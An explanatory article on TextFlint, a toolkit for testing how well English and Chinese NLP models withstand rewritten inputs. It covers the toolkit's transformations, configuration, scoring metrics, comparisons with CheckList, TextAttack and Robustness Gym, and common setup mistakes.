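# TextFlint: a toolkit for testing the robustness of English and Chinese language models

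## What TextFlint is and what it was built to do

TextFlint is an open-source Python toolkit for testing how well English and Chinese language-processing models handle text that differs from their usual test data. The natural language processing (NLP) group at Fudan University in Shanghai released it in March 2021. A user supplies a test set, a collection of examples with known answers. TextFlint can rewrite those examples, select subsets of them, or search for changes that make a particular model fail. The user then compares the model's score on the original examples with its score on the resulting ones.

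TextFlint tests robustness, which is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change in ways that should not make it fail. For example, a model should still recognise a complaint that contains a misspelled word or an extra sentence about the weather.

### Why a high test score can mislead

Developers usually evaluate a model by holding back part of a dataset during training, then counting how many of the model's answers on that part match the labels, which are the answers people marked as correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the held-out examples often share the biases of the training examples, so the score can overstate how well the model performs, and that a single score doesn't show where the model goes wrong.

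In aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA), a model classifies the opinion expressed about one named aspect of a text. In the restaurant review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the correct label for the burgers is "positive". A model that ignored the word "burgers" and detected only the review's positive overall tone would give the same answer, so this example can't show whether a model has identified the opinion about the burgers.

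Models can do well on a standard ABSA test set without knowing which aspect they are meant to judge. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) examined the restaurant reviews of SemEval 2014, the dataset that most ABSA researchers used. In 79.6 per cent of its test examples, every aspect in the sentence attracts the same sentiment. A model they built without the aspect as an input still got 80.62 per cent of the examples right, compared with 83.04 per cent for a similar model that received it. Both were built on BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google.

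When Xing and colleagues added complaints about other aspects to positive reviews ("Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!") and praise to negative ones, the accuracy of the model that never saw the aspect fell from 80.62 to 30.89 per cent. The other model's accuracy fell only from 83.04 to 79.20 per cent, but it dropped more when they reversed the opinion about the target itself, as in "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", going from 90.07 to 63.00 per cent on the affected examples.

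A robust model changes its answer when the correct label changes. For the terrible burgers, the label changes to "negative", so a model that still answers "positive" has failed.

### Transformations, subpopulations and attacks

A transformation is a rule that rewrites a test example without using the model under test. TextFlint has universal transformations, meant for most tasks, and task-specific ones. Adding typing errors is universal, since "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries" can test nearly any English model. Reversing the opinion about the burgers is task-specific, since it only makes sense when the task is to judge opinions about particular aspects of something.

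A subpopulation is a subset of the unaltered test set, chosen by an attribute such as length. The user checks whether the model does worse on, say, the longest fifth of the examples than on the shortest fifth.

An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input that makes a particular model fail, using that model's outputs to guide the search. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 per cent confidence. After an attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100 per cent confidence. Because the search depends on the model being attacked, the resulting sentence may not fool another model, whereas a transformed test set can be used on any number of models.

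### The tasks and how to score them

TextFlint covers 12 tasks. Besides ABSA, four recur in the developers' published results:

- Named entity recognition (NER) is finding and classifying the names of people, places and organisations in a text.
- Natural language inference (NLI) is deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. "The judges heard the actors resigned" does not entail "The judges heard the actors", despite the shared words.
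- Machine reading comprehension (MRC) here means finding the span of a passage that answers a question.
- Chinese word segmentation (CWS) is dividing Chinese text, which has no spaces, into words.

Accuracy, the share of examples the model labels correctly, is used for NLI and ABSA. The strictest score for MRC is exact match, the share of questions for which the model's span matches a reference answer word for word.

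F1 allows for partial success. It combines precision $P$, the share of the items a model returned that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct items that it returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision and recall are calculated over names in NER, words in CWS, and the words of the answer in MRC. For example, if the reference answer in MRC is "Fudan University" and the model returns "at Fudan University", the exact match score is 0, but precision is two thirds, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

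Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. This matters for the restaurant reviews, where 728 of the 1,120 test examples are positive, 196 negative and 196 neutral. A model that labelled every example positive would have an accuracy of 65 per cent and a macro-F1 of about 26.

A fall in any of these scores can be stated in points or as a percentage of the starting score, and researchers often use a per cent sign for both in published work. A fall from 80 to 40 is a drop of 40 points, or a relative drop of 50 per cent. The choice can change which result looks worse. Xing and colleagues measured an average drop across nine models of 46.37 points on laptop reviews and 48.15 points on restaurant reviews, which makes the restaurant test look harder. But the models had started lower on laptop reviews, and the relative drops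 were 64.76 per cent for laptops and 60.36 per cent for restaurants, which makes the laptop test look harder.

### The Fudan group and its two papers

TextFlint builds directly on "Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries", a paper on aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA). Xiaoyu Xing, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang of Fudan were among its six authors and later co-wrote the TextFlint papers. The toolkit includes the earlier paper's ABSA transformations.

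The group described the toolkit in two papers with the same title. The longer one, *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), appeared as a preprint in March 2021, and the group revised it in May. It has 34 authors, all at Fudan's School of Computer Science. It explains the toolkit's design and the linguistic reasoning behind the transformations, and reports results for the five tasks above, tests of commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and an experiment in retraining models on generated data.

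The shorter report, *TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), is a nine-page demonstration paper that the group presented that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. It describes the same software as the long report, but the only table of model results it prints in full is the one for aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA). The long report is more useful for most questions about what the developers measured.

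### Three faults in earlier tools

Gui and colleagues argued that a new toolkit was needed because existing ones lacked complete coverage, natural text and informative results. They called these qualities integrity, acceptability and analyzability.

TextFlint's developers argued that earlier tools offered either general tests, which have difficulty finding the core defects of a given task, or tests that work for only one task. Somebody who wanted to reverse the sentiment of a review and also change the names in it had to combine separate tools. TextFlint puts general and task-specific transformations, along with subpopulations and attacks, in one package and lets users chain transformations.

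Their evidence that general tests miss the core defects is weaker than it looks. They cite NER results in which joining several texts into one barely lowered the average F1 of ten models (from 91.07 to 89.45), while replacing names with ones from another category lowered it from 91.06 to 44.28. But they list joining texts among the transformations specific to NER. Inserting common misspellings, which is a universal transformation, lowered the same models' F1 by 13.55 points on average, which is less than the category swap did but not negligible.

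TextFlint's developers criticized earlier tools for producing unnatural text. They argued that language models insert words uncontrollably, filled-in templates produce combinations that clash, and rules of thumb for choosing words are unstable. A model's failure on a sentence proves little if people would reject that sentence. The developers therefore based their transformations on linguistics. For instance, shortening "will not" to "won't" comes from the study of word forms, and adding needless background information comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. They also paid native speakers to rate samples of the output from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether the text is sensible and natural) and grammaticality (whether it is free of syntax errors). The discussion of validity checks covers how well these ratings show that a rewritten example's label is still correct.

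TextFlint's developers complained that a user who learns only that accuracy fell has little idea what to fix. The toolkit therefore produces a report with charts that group results by linguistic category, such as word forms or syntax. It can also generate extra training examples that target the weaknesses shown in the report.

Gui and colleagues counted 20 universal and 60 task-specific transformations, and thousands of combinations. They generated 6,903 transformed datasets from 24 existing ones across the 12 tasks, and tested 95 models in more than 67,000 evaluations. They reported that almost all the models performed significantly worse. Their most quoted finding is a decline of "more than 50%" in BERT's accuracy on tasks such as ABSA, NER and NLI. They did not specify whether they meant percentage points or a relative drop, so readers have to work that out from the paper's tables.

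### TextFlint beside the tools of early 2021

Three other toolkits were the obvious alternatives when TextFlint appeared, and each started from a different idea of what a tester needs.

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues released in May 2020, uses ideas from ordinary software testing. The user fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names. The columns are three types of test: simple examples with known answers, changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and changes that should shift it in a known direction. To test negation, a user might write a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and have the software generate "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences. One commercial sentiment service failed 76.4 per cent of such cases. The quality of the tests depends on the user's ideas, but the tool does seem to help people come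 up with them. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners, those who had the list of abilities and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests each, compared with 5.8 for those who had neither.

TextAttack focuses on attacks. Morris and colleagues split every attack into a goal, a set of constraints on what may change, a transformation and a search method, and rebuilt 16 published attacks from these parts. The same parts can produce extra training data.

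Robustness Gym, from January 2021, is the toolkit most similar to TextFlint. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) objected that most tools limit users to one style of evaluation, a complaint much like the Fudan group's about coverage. Their toolkit covers subpopulations, transformations, attacks and ready-made evaluation sets, and lets users save and share the resulting collections of tests.

| Tool | Released | Kinds of test | Where the test cases come from |
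|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | May 2020 | Simple examples; changes with a known effect | The user's templates and word lists, plus some ready-made changes |
| TextAttack | May 2020 | Adversarial attacks | A search against the user's model |
| Robustness Gym | January 2021 | Subpopulations, transformations, attacks, evaluation sets | Built-in or user-written builders, existing tools and datasets |
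| TextFlint | March 2021 | Transformations, subpopulations, attacks | Ready-made rules that the user selects; attacks built on TextAttack |

The Fudan group claimed that TextFlint had several advantages over these rivals. They wrote that CheckList covers only a limited part of robustness evaluation, and that TextAttack and Robustness Gym test only general abilities, provide little analysis, and check the quality of their generated text automatically or not at all. In the demonstration paper, Wang and colleagues also called Robustness Gym "a simple aggregation of APIs of various tools" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another).

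These are a competitor's descriptions, and some are too sweeping. Goel and colleagues had designed five subpopulations for summarisation, including one for summaries that depart from the source's wording, and their software generates reports automatically. The criticism about aggregation is also odd, because the group implemented TextFlint's own 16 attacks on top of TextAttack. The criticism about text quality is fairer, at least against TextAttack, whose constraints (such as a grammar checker or a limit on how far a replacement word may differ in meaning) are all automatic.

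TextFlint's clearest addition was a large stock of ready-made transformations for particular tasks, some of them for Chinese. To test an ABSA model, a CheckList user had to think of reversing the opinion about the fries and then write the test, while a TextFlint user could pick that transformation by name.

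## Setting up an evaluation: data, configuration and model

To run TextFlint, a user prepares a file of labelled examples and a configuration file, and usually a wrapper around the model they want to test. Gui and colleagues used a sentiment analysis (SA) job as their example. In SA the model judges the tone of a whole text, rather than the opinion about one aspect of it. Their model was TextCNN, a neural network for classifying text that dates from 2014. One command starts the job:

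`textflint --dataset input_file --config config.json`

### From the input file to the report

The input file is in JSON or CSV, two common plain-text formats for structured data. The package's download page, TextFlint's *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, has two JSON examples for SA. One has the text "Titanic is my favorite movie." under the key "x", the label "pos" under "y", and an identifying number.

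TextFlint converts each example into a Sample, an object with the same structure for every example of a task. A Sample consists of Fields, which hold basic data such as text. An SA Sample has one text to change, while an NLI Sample has two, the premise and the hypothesis. The Sample also provides the operations that transformations share, such as splitting a text into words, finding parts of speech and replacing the word at a given position. A programmer can therefore write a transformation that adds typing errors once and use it for many tasks.

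A Dataset is a collection of Samples. It loads them, checks their format and saves them, and it can download public datasets through Hugging Face's libraries. Config holds the job's settings. FlintModel is the wrapper, a small piece of Python that the user writes to pass examples to the model and return its predictions. The model can use any deep-learning framework.

The Engine loads the data, settings and model, generates the new test sets, scores the model and produces the report. To use TextFlint inside another Python program, a user can call the Engine directly or call its loading, generating and reporting steps separately.

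Attacks are the only one of the three kinds of test that use the model while generating text. In the source code of TextFlint's generator, the functions for transformations, subpopulations and attacks all receive the data, but only the attack function also receives the model. A transformation such as Ocr, which imitates scanning errors in printed text ("l1ke" for "like"), picks and alters words by rule, so it doesn't need the model's predictions. An attack uses the model's prediction scores to guide its search, so it can't run without a FlintModel.

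This separation lets someone generate the transformed files on one computer and score a model elsewhere, for instance through a commercial service that only returns answers. In TextFlint's documentation, the model is optional for the same reason. Without one, the Engine saves the generated files and the user scores the model. A user who has computed the scores separately may still be able to produce the charts, because the Engine's reporting step takes the evaluation results as a Python dictionary, although Gui and colleagues described FlintModel as necessary for the report.

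### The configuration, line by line

The TextCNN example has five settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `task` | `"SA"` | Selects the data format and the transformations available for sentiment analysis |
| `out_dir` | `"./DATA/"` | Names the folder for the generated files |
| `flint_model` | `"./textcnn_model.py"` | Points to the Python file that contains the wrapped model |
| `trans_methods` | `["Ocr", ["InsertAdv", "SwapNamedEnt"]]` | Requests one test set from Ocr and another from a chained pair |
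| `trans_config` | `{"Ocr": {"trans_p": 0.3}}` | Sets the share of words that Ocr alters |

The inner brackets in `trans_methods` create the chain. TextFlint first applies InsertAdv, which puts an adverb before a verb. It then applies SwapNamedEnt to the result to replace the name of a person, place or organisation with another of the same kind. "I don't like the actor Tim Hill" might become "I don't really like the actor James Dean". If the user leaves out the inner brackets, TextFlint produces two separate test sets, one with extra adverbs and one with different names.

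Many sentences contain no name, so SwapNamedEnt can't change them. When it is chained with a transformation that adds an adverb, the generator treats the pair as a single transformation and keeps whatever it returns. The result for a sentence without a name therefore depends on how the chain handles a failed step. If the chain returns nothing, the sentence is dropped, and every remaining example has both changes. If it returns the last successful version, the test set also contains sentences with only a new adverb, which weakens the test of the combination. A user can check which happens by also running SwapNamedEnt alone. If the chained set is larger than the SwapNamedEnt set, some of its examples have only the adverb.

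Running each step alone also helps to show whether the adverbs or the names caused a fall in accuracy on the chained set.

Each Sample records which words a transformation may alter. Typos, which inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter, skips words that an earlier transformation has modified, so applying Ocr and then Typos should spread the errors over different words instead of garbling the same word twice.

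### How many words a transformation alters

Three parameters control most transformations that replace words. `trans_p` is the share of words to alter, `trans_min` is the minimum number and `trans_max` the maximum. Their general defaults are 0.1, 1 and 10. In the source code for word replacement, TextFlint multiplies `trans_p` by the length of the text, rounds down, and then applies the two limits. With the default limits, a text of $L$ words and a share $p$ give

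$$n = \min\bigl(10,\ \max(1,\ \lfloor pL \rfloor)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of words to alter and $\lfloor pL \rfloor$ is the product rounded down.

| Length of text | Words altered at 0.1 | Words altered at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 0.8 rounds down to 0, and the minimum raises it to **1** (12.5% of the text) | 2.4 rounds down to **2** (25%) |
| 25 words | 2.5 rounds down to **2** (8%) | 7.5 rounds down to **7** (28%) |
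| 150 words | 15, which the maximum cuts to **10** (6.7%) | 45, which the maximum cuts to **10** (6.7%) |

Tripling `trans_p` to 0.3 changes nothing for the 150-word text, because at that setting any text of 34 words or more reaches the maximum of ten altered words. A 300-word film review would also have only ten altered words, about 3 per cent of the total. Testing long reviews more harshly requires raising `trans_max` too. The maximum can also distort comparisons between short and long texts, since a model may seem more robust on long ones just because TextFlint altered a smaller share of their words.

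The formula gives an upper limit because it counts every token (a word or punctuation mark), while TextFlint doesn't alter punctuation, words marked as protected in the record, or stop words (very common words such as "the"). A 25-token sentence with four eligible words can have at most four alterations, even if the formula gives seven. If no word is eligible, the transformation returns nothing, despite the minimum of 1.

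Some transformations have their own default for `trans_p`. Ocr's is 0.2, according to TextFlint's documentation, and the TextCNN example raises it to 0.3, which alters seven words in a 25-word sentence instead of five. The default for Typos is 0.3. If a user runs both without setting `trans_p` and Typos reduces a model's performance more, that may only be because it introduces more errors.

The documentation of both transformations describes `trans_p` as the percentage of characters altered in each word. This is misleading, at least for Typos. The source code for Typos passes `trans_p` to the general rule above, which counts words, and then changes at most one character in each chosen word. SwapNamedEnt doesn't use this rule, and TextFlint's documentation lists no `trans_p` parameter for it.

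### Why each transformation has its own original set

No transformation can change every example. SwapNamedEnt needs a name, and SpellingError needs a word that appears in its dictionary of common misspellings. When a transformation returns nothing for an example, the generator leaves that example out of both the transformed set and the matching set of originals.

TextFlint saves two files per transformation, one with the original examples and one with the altered versions. For the two sentences on the download page, the Keyboard transformation, which imitates typing errors, produces `ori_Keyboard_2.json` and `trans_Keyboard_2.json`. The second file includes the altered sentence "Titanic is my favorite m0vie." The number in the file name is the count of transformed examples. SwapNamedEnt could change only one of the two sentences, presumably the one about Tim Hill, so its file of originals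 is named `ori_SwapNamedEnt_1.json`.

The right baseline for a model's score on a transformed file is its score on the paired original file, not on the full test set, because the examples that a transformation can change may be easier or harder than the rest.

Of the 1,120 test examples in the restaurant reviews, Gui and colleagues chose 847 with obvious opinion words. They could use all 847 for RevTgt, which reverses the opinion about the target aspect, and for AddDiff, which adds opposite opinions about other aspects. They could use only 582 for RevNon, which reverses opinions about other aspects in the same sentence, because it needs a sentence that has another aspect with the same sentiment as the target. The ten models averaged 86.83 per cent accuracy on the 847 original examples and 87.78 per cent on the 582 originals used for RevNon.

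Sentences with obvious opinion words are easier than the full test set. When Xing and colleagues reversed the target opinion in such sentences, the score of the BERT model that received the aspect fell from 90.07 to 63.00 per cent, a drop of 27.07 points. Measured from the model's score on the full test set, 83.04 per cent, the drop would be 20.04 points, about a quarter smaller.

The same error can make a model appear to improve when the transformation is milder. The score of LCF-BERT, another model in the TextFlint experiments, fell from 90.32 to 86.78 per cent under AddDiff. The model would appear to have improved if the second figure were compared with a lower score on the full test set.

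The paired originals also help to catch errors in a table of results. RevTgt and AddDiff used the same 847 originals, so each model should have the same original accuracy under both. Nine of the ten models do, but TD-LSTM has 86.42 per cent under RevTgt and 84.42 per cent under AddDiff. The printed average of 86.83 is correct only if TD-LSTM's accuracy is 86.42, so 84.42 is probably a misprint.

By default, TextFlint makes at most one new version of each example per transformation. A user can raise this limit with `max_trans`, but the original and transformed files then no longer match one to one. An example with three altered versions appears three times in the transformed file, so it counts for more in the transformed score than in the original score. The user can match the versions to their originals by their identifying numbers and average their results before comparing the scores.

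### What the report contains

Gui and colleagues published a sample report with three charts for BERT on CoNLL 2003, a standard NER dataset. A radar chart summarizes the model's performance by linguistic category. The second chart groups the individual transformations under those categories, so a reader can see whether the failures cluster in, say, word forms or syntax. A bar chart shows the model's performance under each transformation.

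The bar chart is the most useful of the three for deciding what to fix. A category's poor result on the radar chart may come from one severe transformation or several moderate ones, which need different fixes. The count in each file name helps in interpreting the bars, because if a transformation could change only 40 examples, a drop of 5 points means two more wrong answers.

The report can also cover subpopulations, attacks, and bias relating to gender or location. Its format is PDF or LaTeX according to Gui and colleagues, but HTML according to the Engine's documentation.

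### Mistakes in setup and how they show

Some mistakes stop the job with an error message. Others produce the wrong test sets or misleading scores without an error, so the user has to notice them in the output. Running the job on ten or twenty examples first and reading the paired files side by side will reveal most of them.

| Mistake | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Misspelling a transformation in `trans_methods`, such as "OCR" for "Ocr" | An error that the method "is not allowed" for the task |
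| Misspelling "Ocr" or `trans_p` in `trans_config` | No error; Ocr runs at its default of 0.2 |
| Passing the generator a Dataset that belongs to another task | An error that the sample type "is not compatible" with the task |
| Naming a text field that the examples lack | An error that TextFlint can't find the attribute |
| Supplying an empty file | An error that the input dataset is empty |
| Leaving out `trans_methods` | A long run and many files, because TextFlint applies every transformation allowed for the task |
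| Leaving out the inner brackets of a chain | One pair of files for each step, and none for the combination |
| Leaving out `flint_model` | New test sets but no scores |
| Raising `trans_p` but not `trans_max` for long texts | Still no more than ten altered words in each text |
| Setting `max_trans` above 1 | More examples in the transformed file than in the original file |
| Returning labels from the wrapper in a different form from the file, such as "positive" for "pos" | A very low score on the original examples as well as on the transformed ones |

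## Choosing transformations for English and Chinese

Before choosing a transformation, a user needs to know whether it changes the correct label, since that determines whether a robust model should change its answer.

According to TextFlint's download page, the toolkit has 20 universal and 60 task-specific transformations. The table underneath lists all 20 universal ones but only 50 task-specific ones, and it covers 11 tasks instead of 12. The developers may have counted the universal transformations as the twelfth task, since the software gives them their own module beside the 11 task modules.

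### What happens to the label

Most transformations, such as those that add misspellings or irrelevant remarks, leave the label alone.

Other transformations include a rule for setting the new label. RevTgt reverses the opinion about the burgers, so it also changes "positive" to "negative". In NLI, SwapAnt turns entailments into contradictions, and NumWord sets the label to "contradiction" regardless of the original label.

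The transformations that need the most care keep the label correct for some tasks but not for others. SwapAntWordNet, which Gui and colleagues call SwapAnt, replaces adjectives with their opposites. Changing "The soup was good" to "The soup was bad" doesn't change any word's part of speech, so it is a fair test for a part-of-speech tagger, which marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. But it reverses the sentiment, and the transformation has no rule for changing the label from "positive" to "negative", so a sentiment model that read the new sentence correctly would be marked wrong.

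ReverseNeg has the same problem, because it turns "John lives in Ireland" into "John doesn't live in Ireland". Gui and colleagues recommend antonyms and added negations for tagging, NER and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which), but their table of human ratings also includes antonym swaps on ABSA reviews. So users can't assume that labels stay correct just because TextFlint offers a transformation for a task.

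It is especially easy to make a label wrong in tasks that compare two sentences. If a premise and a hypothesis both mention Paris, and SwapNamedEnt changes the name in only one of them, the premise may no longer entail the hypothesis. Swapping a number or a verb's tense in one sentence carries the same risk.

| Label | Universal transformations | Task-specific transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Normally stays | Typos, Keyboard, Ocr, SpellingError, Contraction, WordCase, Punctuation, TwitterType, AppendIrr, InsertAdv, BackTrans, both kinds of SwapSyn | RevNon and AddDiff (ABSA); AddSent (NLI); everything for NER, MRC and sentiment analysis |
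| Set by a rule | None | RevTgt (ABSA); SwapAnt, NumWord and Overlap (NLI) |
| Stays for some tasks only | SwapAntWordNet, ReverseNeg, SwapNum, SwapNamedEnt, Tense, MLMSuggestion, Prejudice | SwapMultiPOS, which changes a sentence's meaning and so suits only part-of-speech tagging |

Prejudice replaces names by gender or region, which matters mostly for tests of bias.

### The developers' linguistic groups

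Gui and colleagues arranged the catalogue differently, by the branch of linguistics that inspired each transformation:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | The forms of words | Contraction, Tense, SwapPrefix, Typos |
| Word relations | Words that could fill the same slot in a sentence | SwapSyn, SwapAnt, SwapNum |
| Syntax | How words combine into phrases and sentences | SwapNamedEnt, MLMSuggestion, RevTgt, InsertAdv |
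| Pragmatics | How context affects meaning | AppendIrr, AddSum, ConcatSent, AddSentDiverse |

The pragmatics group is based mainly on Grice's maxims of conversation. For example, AddSum adds a film's summary to a review that mentions the film, which breaks the maxim of giving no more information than the listener needs. ConcatSent breaks the maxim of relevance by joining unrelated sentences. The "model related" group exploits known tendencies of language models, such as relying on where in a passage the answer usually appears.

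The grouping helps a user notice what a test plan leaves out. For example, a plan with only Typos, Keyboard and Ocr has three tests of word forms but none of syntax. The grouping also explains the categories on the report's radar chart.

The linguistic groups don't show whether a transformation changes the label. SwapSyn and SwapAnt are both under word relations, but SwapSyn preserves a review's sentiment while SwapAnt may reverse it. RevTgt and RevNon are both under syntax, but only RevTgt changes the ABSA label. Some transformations also fit their group poorly. Typing errors, for example, are under morphology but have little to do with how a language forms words. Choosing by label and task first, then using the groups to look for gaps, works better than starting with the groups.

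### Typing, keyboard and scanning errors

Typos, Keyboard and Ocr all damage the spelling of a few words. They differ in the kind of mistake they imitate.

The Typos transformation randomly edits one letter of a word, for example changing "Ireland" to "Irland". TextFlint's developers credit the idea to the 2017 paper *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Because the edit is random, it sometimes produces mistakes that few people would make.

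The Keyboard transformation imitates typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. It turns "word" into "worf" and "ambiguous" into "amviguius".

Ocr imitates scanning errors, which depend on the shapes of the characters. For example, "t" looks like "+", so "cat" can become "ca+".

A fourth option, SpellingError, draws on a dictionary of common misspellings, so it introduces mistakes that people really make, such as "difinately".

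All four transformations can turn a familiar word into a string that the model has rarely or never seen, so running all of them mostly repeats one test. The choice should depend on the source of the text. Keyboard suits messages and reviews that people type, and Ocr suits scanned invoices. The label usually stays the same, but a random edit occasionally produces a different real word. Changing "The service was bad" to "The service was bat" merely makes the sentence odd, but changing "a fair price" to "a fail price" introduces a negative word that could make the original label wrong.

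### Synonyms, suggested words and back-translation

Both versions of SwapSyn are designed to replace a word without changing the sentence's meaning. For example, "He loves NLP" might become "He likes NLP".

SwapSynWordNet takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several groups, so the replacement may be a synonym for the wrong meaning. For example, "bank" has different synonyms in a sentence about money than in one about a river.

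SwapSynWordEmbedding replaces a word with one that has a similar embedding in GloVe. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. These include opposites such as "good" and "bad", so the replacement isn't necessarily a synonym. WordNet is the safer choice for sentiment analysis and NLI, where replacing a word with its opposite can change the correct answer.

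MLMSuggestion guarantees less about meaning. It uses a masked language model, a model such as BERT that learned to fill in missing words. The process has three steps:

1. It hides part of the sentence, so that "This is a good history lesson" becomes "This is a good".
2. The language model proposes ways to fill the gap, such as "story", "data set" and "for you".
3. It keeps "story" and "data set", which are grammatically of the same kind as "history lesson", and discards "for you".

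The last step checks grammar but not meaning, so a sentence about a good data set can become one about a good history lesson. Both sentences are positive, and the sentiment label will usually still be correct if the word "good" is kept. A natural language inference (NLI) label may no longer be correct, because a premise about a data set doesn't entail a hypothesis about a lesson.

Another concern is that text generated with BERT might be unusually easy for BERT. *MERGE* (2025) tested this with its own NLI method, which uses masked language models to make small word replacements that preserve the reasoning. It found that evaluating models on this data didn't favour the models that generated it, and that the models tested still generalised poorly to the altered problems. This is some reassurance for users of MLMSuggestion, although MLMSuggestion, unlike *MERGE*, wasn't designed to keep the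 NLI label.

BackTrans translates the text into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. "The waiter took ages to bring the bill" might become "It took the waiter a long time to bring the bill". Unlike SwapSyn, it can change word order and grammar as well as words, so it tests whether a model depends on a particular phrasing. The user has little control over the result, since any detail lost in translation is missing from the test example.

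### Opinions about an aspect

Xing and colleagues devised all three of TextFlint's transformations for aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA). In a sentence that praises both burgers and fries, RevTgt changes the description of the burgers from "tasty" to "terrible". It also replaces "and" with "but", because the two opinions now conflict. RevNon reverses the opinion about the fries instead, as in "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", so the label for the burgers stays positive.

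AddDiff also keeps the target's label. It adds comments on other aspects, such as poor service, so it works on reviews that mention only one aspect, where RevNon has nothing to reverse.

A user who relies on the table on TextFlint's download page may pick the wrong transformation, because the table swaps the definitions of RevNon and AddDiff.

RevTgt alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish between aspects. If a review says only "Tasty burgers", changing it to "Terrible burgers" reverses the tone of the whole text, so a model that ignores the aspect can still get it right. RevTgt needs to be paired with AddDiff or RevNon, which add a conflicting opinion that the model has to disregard.

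### Names of people, places and organisations

One piece of code, called SwapEnt, carries out three of the five NER transformations: OOV, CrossCategory and SwapLonger. It goes through the names in a sentence, looks up each name's tag (person, organisation or location), and picks a random replacement from a list stored under that tag. The new name inherits the old tag. Only the list differs:

- OOV, short for "out of vocabulary", uses names that a model is unlikely to have met in training.
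- CrossCategory uses names that can belong to more than one category, or to a different category from the original.
- SwapLonger uses long names.

The descriptions of SwapLonger don't match TextFlint's source code. Gui and colleagues describe it as spelling out acronyms, so that "USTC" becomes "University of Science and Technology of China". The code instead replaces a name with any long name that has the same tag, so "USTC" could become a different organisation. The documentation also describes SwapLonger as replacing names shorter than a threshold, but the code has no threshold and will replace a name that is already long.

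A model may score poorly under SwapLonger because it handles long names badly or because the particular organisations on the list are unfamiliar to it. Running OOV as well gives some idea of how much unfamiliar names lower the score.

CrossCategory is harder to interpret because it replaces the name but keeps the original tag. In Gui and colleagues' example, "I love NLP" becomes "I love Shanghai". If the sentence gives no clue to the intended category, a model that relies on what it has learned about the name will predict a different tag. The validity of the labels therefore depends on whether a reader could recover the original tag from the context.

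The code replaces a name only if its tag is exactly PER, ORG or LOC. Some datasets write PERSON instead of PER, so a user may need to rename the tags first.

EntTypos puts spelling errors into names and leaves the rest of the sentence and all the tags unchanged. According to TextFlint's source code, it chooses one word of each name at random and makes one edit, which can be inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or swapping two letters. By default it doesn't change the first letter, so "Shanghai" might become "Shenghai". If a swap leaves the word unchanged because the two letters are identical, the code tries a different kind of edit. EntTypos isn't restricted to three tags, so it can also misspell other kinds of names, such as those of products.

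ConcatSent joins several examples into one longer text and keeps all their tags. It leaves the names unchanged, so it tests only whether extra length and an abrupt change of subject cause the model to make mistakes.

### Questions about a passage

AddSentDiverse adds a distractor, a sentence that seems to answer the question but doesn't. The developers adapted it from *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search* (2020), which used such sentences to make reading-comprehension models generalise better.

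TextFlint's documentation gives an example of a transformation that adds a distractor sentence to a passage. For the question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?", the transformation changes the names and the number, invents an answer, and rearranges the result as a statement: "The UNICEF team of Kew Gardens represented the UNICEF at Champ Bowl 40." It inserts this statement before the sentence that contains the real answer. The distractor shares words and structure with the question, so it should mislead a model that matches patterns. The correct answer stays the same because the distractor is about a different, fictional event.

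Turning a question into a statement requires grammatical analysis. TextFlint uses CoreNLP for this, a separate program written in Java, so a user who hasn't installed Java can't run AddSentDiverse.

PerturbAnswer rewrites the sentence containing the answer, using fixed rules meant to preserve its meaning. A model passes if it can still find the answer in the reworded sentence. Two related transformations, PerturbQuestion-MLM and PerturbQuestion-BackTrans, rephrase the question and leave the passage unchanged.

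ModifyPos rotates the sentences of the passage. In a four-sentence passage, the third and fourth sentences might move ahead of the first and second. The answer keeps the same wording but appears in a different place, which exposes a model that has learned to favour a particular position, such as the opening sentence. Rotation can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which occasionally makes a passage harder for people too.

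### Premises and hypotheses

Of the four NLI transformations, only AddSent makes small edits to existing pairs, although the names of all four suggest that they do. SwapAnt and NumWord discard the original hypothesis, and Overlap builds new pairs from templates.

SwapAnt follows *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), a collection of deliberately difficult NLI examples. TextFlint's source code accepts only pairs whose label is "entailment", and processes them in these steps:

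1. It goes through the words of the premise and uses Lesk, an algorithm that compares a sentence with dictionary definitions, to guess which WordNet meaning of each word applies.
2. It looks for a word that has an antonym in WordNet and also appears in the hypothesis.
3. It copies the premise, replaces that word with its antonym, and makes the copy the new hypothesis.
4. It sets the label to "contradiction".

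For example, the premise might be "The company reported a loss in spring" and the hypothesis "The company made a loss". If Lesk picks the financial meaning of "loss", the new hypothesis is "The company reported a gain in spring". The model has to detect that one word makes two otherwise identical sentences incompatible.

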